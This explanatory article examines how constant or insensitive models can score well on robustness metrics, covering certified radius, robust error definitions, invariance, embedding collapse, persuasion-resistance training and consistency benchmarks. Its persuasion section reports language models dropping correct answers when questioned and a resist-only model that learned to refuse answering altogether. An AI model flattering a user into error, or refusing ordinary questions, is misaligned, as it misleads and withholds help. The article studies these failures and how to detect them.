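An attack lowered R-Adapt's accuracy on the tissue images by only 2.8 percentage points, but a constant classifier would do even better by this measure, because its accuracy would not drop at all. Researchers have found less obvious forms of this problem in the scores they use to compare models and in the goals they train models on.

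### The average certified radius

Testing a classifier with attacks can't prove that it is robust, because a stronger attack may exist. Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee instead. It adds random normal noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy, and returns the most common answer.

Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. If an adversary moves the image by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The new cloud overlaps the old one, so p can fall only so far. In the worst case, the copies that get this answer all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and the adversary moves the image straight toward the other side. The probability then drops to

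$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma\big),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The answer stays the most common one as long as this exceeds 1/2, which is true for every r below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

R is the certified radius of the image. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it is 0.64.

Nobody knows p exactly, so the certificate uses a lower bound estimated from N noisy copies. If all N copies get the same answer, we can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.001<sup>1/N</sup>, since a smaller p would produce N identical answers less than 0.1% of the time. This bound is 0.871 for 50 copies and 0.99993 for 100,000.

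Researchers have often ranked methods by the average certified radius over a set of test images, counting 0 for each image the smoothed classifier gets wrong. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that a constant classifier can make this average as large as we like. If there are K classes, a classifier that always picks the most common one is right on at least 1/K of the images. Noise never changes its answer, so all N copies agree, and at confidence 1 − α

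$$\text{average certified radius} \ge \frac{\sigma}{K}\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/N}\big).$$

As N grows, α<sup>1/N</sup> approaches 1 and the right side grows without limit. The score exceeds M if N is larger than ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ). The paper prints this fraction upside down, but the conclusion still holds.

Their example has two equally common classes, a σ of 1 and a confidence of 99.9%. It compares the constant model with a classifier that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, so its smoothed version gets every image right. The last row extends the example with the same formulas.

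| Noisy copies per image | Constant classifier | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The constant model misclassifies half of the images but still scores higher than the other model in three of the four rows. With more than 200 copies it always scores higher, because the other model's radius cannot exceed 1.28.

In practice, the constant model is less of a problem than the theorem suggests. With ten classes, σ = 1 and the usual 100,000 copies per image, it scores only 0.38, and it would need about 10<sup>24</sup> copies per image to score 1. More noise would also raise its score, because its radius is proportional to σ. At σ = 3 it would score 1.14, but researchers normally compare methods at the same σ, which prevents it from gaining an advantage this way.

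The table shows results on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, with a constant model added for comparison. CAT-RS was the best earlier method by this score.

| Training | Average certified radius | Right without perturbation | Certified right at radius 1 | Certified right at radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise only | 0.534 | 51.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.844 | 42.0% | 31.1% | 20.6% |
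| Constant | 0.38 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The methods with higher scores get fewer unperturbed images right, because the radius rises steeply as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds as much to the score as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one, and an image with p below 1/2 adds nothing. A method can therefore score well by making its model nearly certain on easy images and neglecting hard ones. Sun and colleagues did this on purpose. At σ = 1 they discarded 42% of the training images partway through training, because the model still misclassified most of their noisy copies, and they got the highest score on CIFAR-10. A constant model doesn't get the highest score in this setting, but a model can raise its score by becoming more like a constant one.

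Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 papers on randomized smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten adapted the model and claimed the best results so far. Eight of those ten used the average certified radius, and seven made the claim without being better at every radius.

They recommend instead reporting the share of images certified correct at each radius. If different users can run different numbers of noisy copies, they recommend reporting the whole distribution of p, measured with a large N. This distribution shows, for every value between 0.5 and 1, the share of images on which the model's accuracy under noise is at least that high. One model counts as better only if its share is higher everywhere. In the two-class example, the rival's share is 100% up to 0.9 and 0% above that, while the constant's is 50% throughout, so neither is better by this standard. The curves still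 show that the constant is wrong about half of the images.

### Two definitions of robust error

The usual robust error is unfair to a model if the perturbation changes the correct answer, because it still counts only the original answer as right. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2021), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, set this definition beside one that uses the correct answer for the perturbed input. Write h for the model and c for the correct rule, and suppose an adversary can turn x into any z within a set distance. The input x counts as an error if, for some such z,

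$$\text{constant-in-the-ball: } h(z) \ne c(x), \qquad \text{exact-in-the-ball: } h(z) \ne c(z).$$

Suppose an alarm should sound only if three sensors are all on. The eight combinations of on and off are equally likely, and the adversary can flip one sensor. The adversary can silence a correct alarm when all three are on and set it off when exactly two are on. These are four of the eight combinations, so the correct rule has a constant-in-the-ball error of 50%. An alarm that never sounds is wrong only when all three sensors are on, so its error is 12.5%.

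A parity rule, which reports whether the number of sensors that are on is odd, shows an even sharper contrast. Flipping any one sensor changes the correct answer, so the correct rule counts as wrong on every input under this definition.

| Task and rule | Ordinary error | Constant-in-the-ball error | Exact-in-the-ball error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, correct rule | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Alarm, never sounds | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
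| Parity, correct rule | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Parity, always "odd" | 50% | 50% | 100% |

On both tasks, a constant model scores better than the true function under the constant-in-the-ball definition but worse under the exact-in-the-ball definition. Pang and colleagues propose an error that makes the same correction for class probabilities.

Gourdeau and colleagues use the exact version for the rest of their paper, but it is harder to apply in practice because it requires correct answers for perturbed inputs that nobody has labelled. The usual definition requires only the labels in the data set. Suppose the correct rule copies either sensor 1 or sensor 2, and the two sensors always agree in the data. We cannot learn from the data, however much we have, which sensor matters. If the adversary flips one sensor, the two disagree, and any answer the model gives is wrong under one of the two rules.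 The model's exact-in-the-ball error, averaged over the two rules, is therefore at least 50%. The exact definition measures the right thing, but a learner needs some outside knowledge of which changes matter to satisfy it.

### Robust models that missed real changes

Image classifiers show the same fault as the silent alarm. In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues found that they could change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing a network's internal activity. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues asked whether training for robustness makes this insensitivity worse. They started from the constant classifier and concluded that the debate about accuracy and robustness needs three measures: accuracy, sensitivity to irrelevant changes, and response to relevant ones.

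A less extreme example is a digit classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying the image. Rounding defeated the adversary in Nakkiran's task, where every feature had only two possible values. Digit images also contain shades of gray, so a faint line can turn a 1 into a 4 for a human reader but disappear when the classifier rounds the pixels.

To test real models, researchers took a handwritten digit and searched the training set for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes in size. They then copied only the pixels that mattered into the original image, about 26 of the 784 on average. Forty people judged 100 of these altered images. For about half of the images, at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new digit.

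An ordinary model agreed with people 54% of the time on the altered images that people read as a new digit. Five robust models scored between 27% and 58%, and two of them scored higher than the ordinary one. A year later, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, from the same group, reported the same scores for the five robust models but 80% for the ordinary one. The later paper's statement that every robust model did worse than the ordinary one therefore depends on which ordinary model we choose.

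Another experiment in the later paper gives stronger evidence for the link between robustness and disagreement with people. The group varied only the training radius, and even models trained at a radius below 0.1, on a scale where the full brightness range is 1, did worse than an undefended model.

The group also tested a model with a mathematical proof that its robust accuracy was at least 87% when each pixel could change by up to 0.4. On 100 automatically altered images within that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its answers matched people's only 63% of the time. On 50 images that one of the researchers had altered by hand, they matched 12% of the time. People had changed their answers on 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the hand-altered ones, so a model that ignored the alterations completely would get almost exactly the same scores. The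 proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model keeps the original label, even where that label is no longer right.

A smaller radius would help, but no single radius separates harmless changes from those that alter what an image shows. In one photograph, replacing a tennis ball with a strawberry was a change of Euclidean length 23.2, while adding nearly invisible noise was a change of length 24.3. A classifier that ignores all changes up to length 24.3 must therefore miss the strawberry. Tramèr and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding a distance measure without this fault is as hard as solving the classification task.

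The paper's explanation for the provably robust model's good results on ordinary test images is that the digits in the data set are unusually tidy. They are centred and upright, so crude features predict the digit well and survive large perturbations. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, although it isn't what makes a digit an 8. As with the two sensors that always agree, a model can't learn from this data which feature matters. Training on slightly rotated and shifted copies made the crude features less reliable, and models then agreed with people more often. But models trained against large perturbations still agreed with people less often than the undefended model did.

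Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, tried to fix the fault by training on both kinds of image. They generated 500 altered digits with the earlier group's algorithm, but found that it often mislabelled them. Training an ordinary model on those labels reduced its accuracy on normal digits from 99.9% to 7.9%, so they asked ten people to label the images. The table shows the results with the human labels.

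| Training | Normal digits | Adversarial perturbations | Real changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| On adversarial perturbations | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| On perturbations, then on real changes | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| On both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on the two kinds one after the other made the model lose much of its robustness. Training on both at once gave a better compromise. With both kinds of test image counted equally, that model averaged 75.0%, compared with 73.4% for training on perturbations alone, but with only 100 test images of each kind, the difference could easily be chance.

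All of these experiments used handwritten digits, because in 2020 no one had achieved strong robustness to large perturbations on any other images. Photographs probably have the same problem, since some of the photographs that Bartoldson and colleagues perturbed also no longer matched their labels.

### Learning image features without labels

Some training goals don't use labeled correct answers. One popular method for training image models makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping it and changing its colors. The model turns each copy into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training makes the two embeddings more similar. This is meant to make the embedding record what the copies have in common, such as the presence of a dog.

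If a model is trained only to bring the embeddings of an image's copies closer together, it can reach the lowest possible loss by giving every image the same embedding, which makes the distance between the copies zero. Researchers call this collapse.

VICReg, a method that Bardes, Ponce and LeCun published in 2021, prevents collapse with two extra terms. For a batch of images and embeddings with d coordinates, they are

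$$\text{variance term} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\max(0,\ 1 - s_j), \qquad \text{covariance term} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i \ne j} C_{ij}^2,$$

where s<sub>j</sub> is the standard deviation of coordinate j across the batch and C<sub>ij</sub> is the covariance of coordinates i and j. The variance term penalizes any coordinate that varies too little from one image to the next, so a constant gets the maximum penalty. But a model could satisfy it by repeating one useful number in every coordinate. The covariance term penalizes that.

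Here are three ways to embed four photographs in two coordinates, assuming that both copies of each photograph always get the same embedding.

| Embeddings of the four photographs | Distance between copies | Variance term | Covariance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1), (1, 1), (-1, -1), (-1, -1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1), (1, -1), (-1, 1), (-1, -1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

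All three rows have the same loss under the original goal. With the extra terms, the loss is zero only for the last row, the only one that gives each photograph its own embedding.

LeJEPA, which Balestriero and LeCun published in November 2025, replaces both terms with the stricter requirement that embeddings across many images follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun argue that this distribution gives the lowest error on later tasks when we don't know those tasks in advance. The method checks the requirement by projecting the embeddings onto many random directions and comparing the values along each direction with a normal distribution.

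We can make such a comparison by averaging cos(tx) over the numbers x for several values of t. At t = 2, the average is 0.14 for a standard normal distribution but 1 for a constant output of 0, so the constant fails. The last row of the table also fails, because its first coordinate is always 1 or -1, which gives an average of -0.42. LeJEPA's test works on the same principle and would push the model to spread its embeddings more smoothly.

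Neither method uses correct answers, so neither measures whether the embeddings are useful. A model might satisfy all the terms by recording some property of the photographs that no later user needs. The usual check is to train a simple classifier on the embeddings and measure its accuracy.

### Training a model to keep its answer

Language models often give up a correct answer when a user questions it. If a model is trained to resist such questioning only on examples that reward it for keeping its answer, it can earn full reward by never changing an answer.

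Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, compared training a model only to resist persuasion, only to accept it, and to do each when appropriate. They created the training data by having two small language models debate trivia questions, with several alternative replies at each turn. They scored each reply by whether it was correct and how many correct answers followed from it, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring replies. Balanced training used equal numbers of examples where the model should resist and where it should accept.

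In one kind of test, a user replies to every answer with "I don't think so. Are you sure?", and the score is the model's accuracy before and after that reply. In the other, the model faces attempts to talk it out of a correct answer in half of the dialogues and receives a correction in the other half. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model from 2024. The last row is a calculated baseline that keeps the untrained model's answer whatever the reply.

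| Version | Before "Are you sure?" | After | Keeps a correct answer | Accepts a correction | Both halves together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.1% | 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 65.2% | 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 43.9% | 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 73.2% | 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |
| Never changes its answer | 73.1% | 73.1% | 100% | 0% | 50% |

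The resist-only version is very stable when judged by its drop after the challenge, which was only 0.4 points, but its accuracy was already down to 43.9%. In some training runs, the model learned to refuse to answer questions at all, which is literally a constant output. The resist-only version was worse than the version in the last row even at keeping correct answers, so stubbornness was not its only problem.

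A test of resistance alone would have ranked the resist-only version first, even though it had the worst overall accuracy. On a set of questions where an adversary argues for a false answer, it accepted the falsehood 15% of the time, compared with 23% for the balanced version and 61% for the untrained model.

The "Are you sure?" test has a similar weakness. The balanced version scores 73.4% after the challenge, and a model that never changes its answer scores 73.1%. The challenge contains no information about the correct answer, so ignoring it is a good policy. Only the dialogues with real corrections distinguish the balanced version from the model that never changes its answer.

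Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also studied what determines whether a smaller balanced model changes its answer. The probabilities it assigned to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its choice about 96% of the time. Choosing by these probabilities works well when the model already assigns substantial probability to the right answer. It should work less well when the model assigns a higher probability to a falsehood than to the truth, and balanced training doesn't remove that risk.

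### Scoring consistent correctness

A test can also require answers to be both consistent and correct. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built one from 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model gets full credit for a family only if it is consistently right across the variants and repeated attempts.

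The five best of the 18 models tested were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When the test required consistency, their average fell to 85.8%, with individual scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve every family at least some of the time. About 73% of all wrong answers came from visual perception problems, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text.

Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model has a 97% chance of being right on each of four independent answers, it gets all four right only 89% of the time. The lower figure is still more useful to someone who wants to automate a task and can't check every result. But it probably overstates how often these models fail on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five recent models had got it wrong in four tries.

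A constant model can't exploit this kind of score. If it always answered "4", it would be right about the mugs but fail every family in which any variant had a different answer.

### Tests that expose a constant model

An easy precaution is to report the best constant rule's score alongside the results. For the balanced persuasion test, this baseline is 50%. Balanced training raised the score of Mistral-7B, a smaller model in the same study, from 45.4% to 56.1%. The gain was almost 11 points, but the model finished only 6 points above the baseline because it had started below it.

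If a constant model scores too well on a test, the test may need to change. *FormInv* (2026) measures whether language models judge a mathematical statement the same way when its wording changes. Most of its statements were true, so a model that always answered "true" would have seemed accurate and consistent. The designers therefore wrote a false version of each of 50 theorems by making one subtle edit, such as dropping a necessary condition. A model that always answers "true" is right on only half the statements in these pairs.

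Reporting error alongside sensitivity is just as easy, and it matters outside the laboratory too. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a medical triage model whose urgency rating changed for 31.5% of messages when only the capitalization changed. The paper proposes a safety check, not yet built, that would run the model on the message and on a slightly altered copy, and use the rating only if the two results agree. It also explains that this check is not enough, because if a software component is missing, the model may ignore the message and always return the most common rating. The two results would then always agree, and the check would approve every rating. Comparing a sample of ratings with a nurse's would catch this, as would testing the model on a few messages known to be urgent.

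The test messages work because their correct answer is different. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea to scoring models that rate how well a caption fits a picture. It measures how much the rating changes when the caption is reworded, which should be small. It also measures how often the rating falls when the caption is made false, for instance by naming the wrong object or color. A model that gives every caption the same rating gets a perfect 0 on the first measure but 0% on the second, where guessing would give about 50%.

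Ismailov and Asanova recommend rewarding both kinds of behavior in training as well as in tests. Better reasoning doesn't seem to be a substitute, since the reasoning versions of the models they tested responded to changes in meaning less often than the ordinary versions.

A test for over-insensitivity should also use the same form of change that the model learned to ignore. *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms* (2026) studied models that solve problems on networks of points joined by lines. The models had been trained to ignore extra pieces attached to a network, which never affected the answer in the training data. When the researchers edited the original part of the network so that the answer changed, one of the models seemed unimpaired. The damage appeared only when they attached a piece that changed the answer, because the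 model had learned to respond less to anything attached. The paper suggests adding answer-changing attachments to the training data but does not test this, and it leaves open whether a model trained that way would also respond to kinds of change it had never seen.
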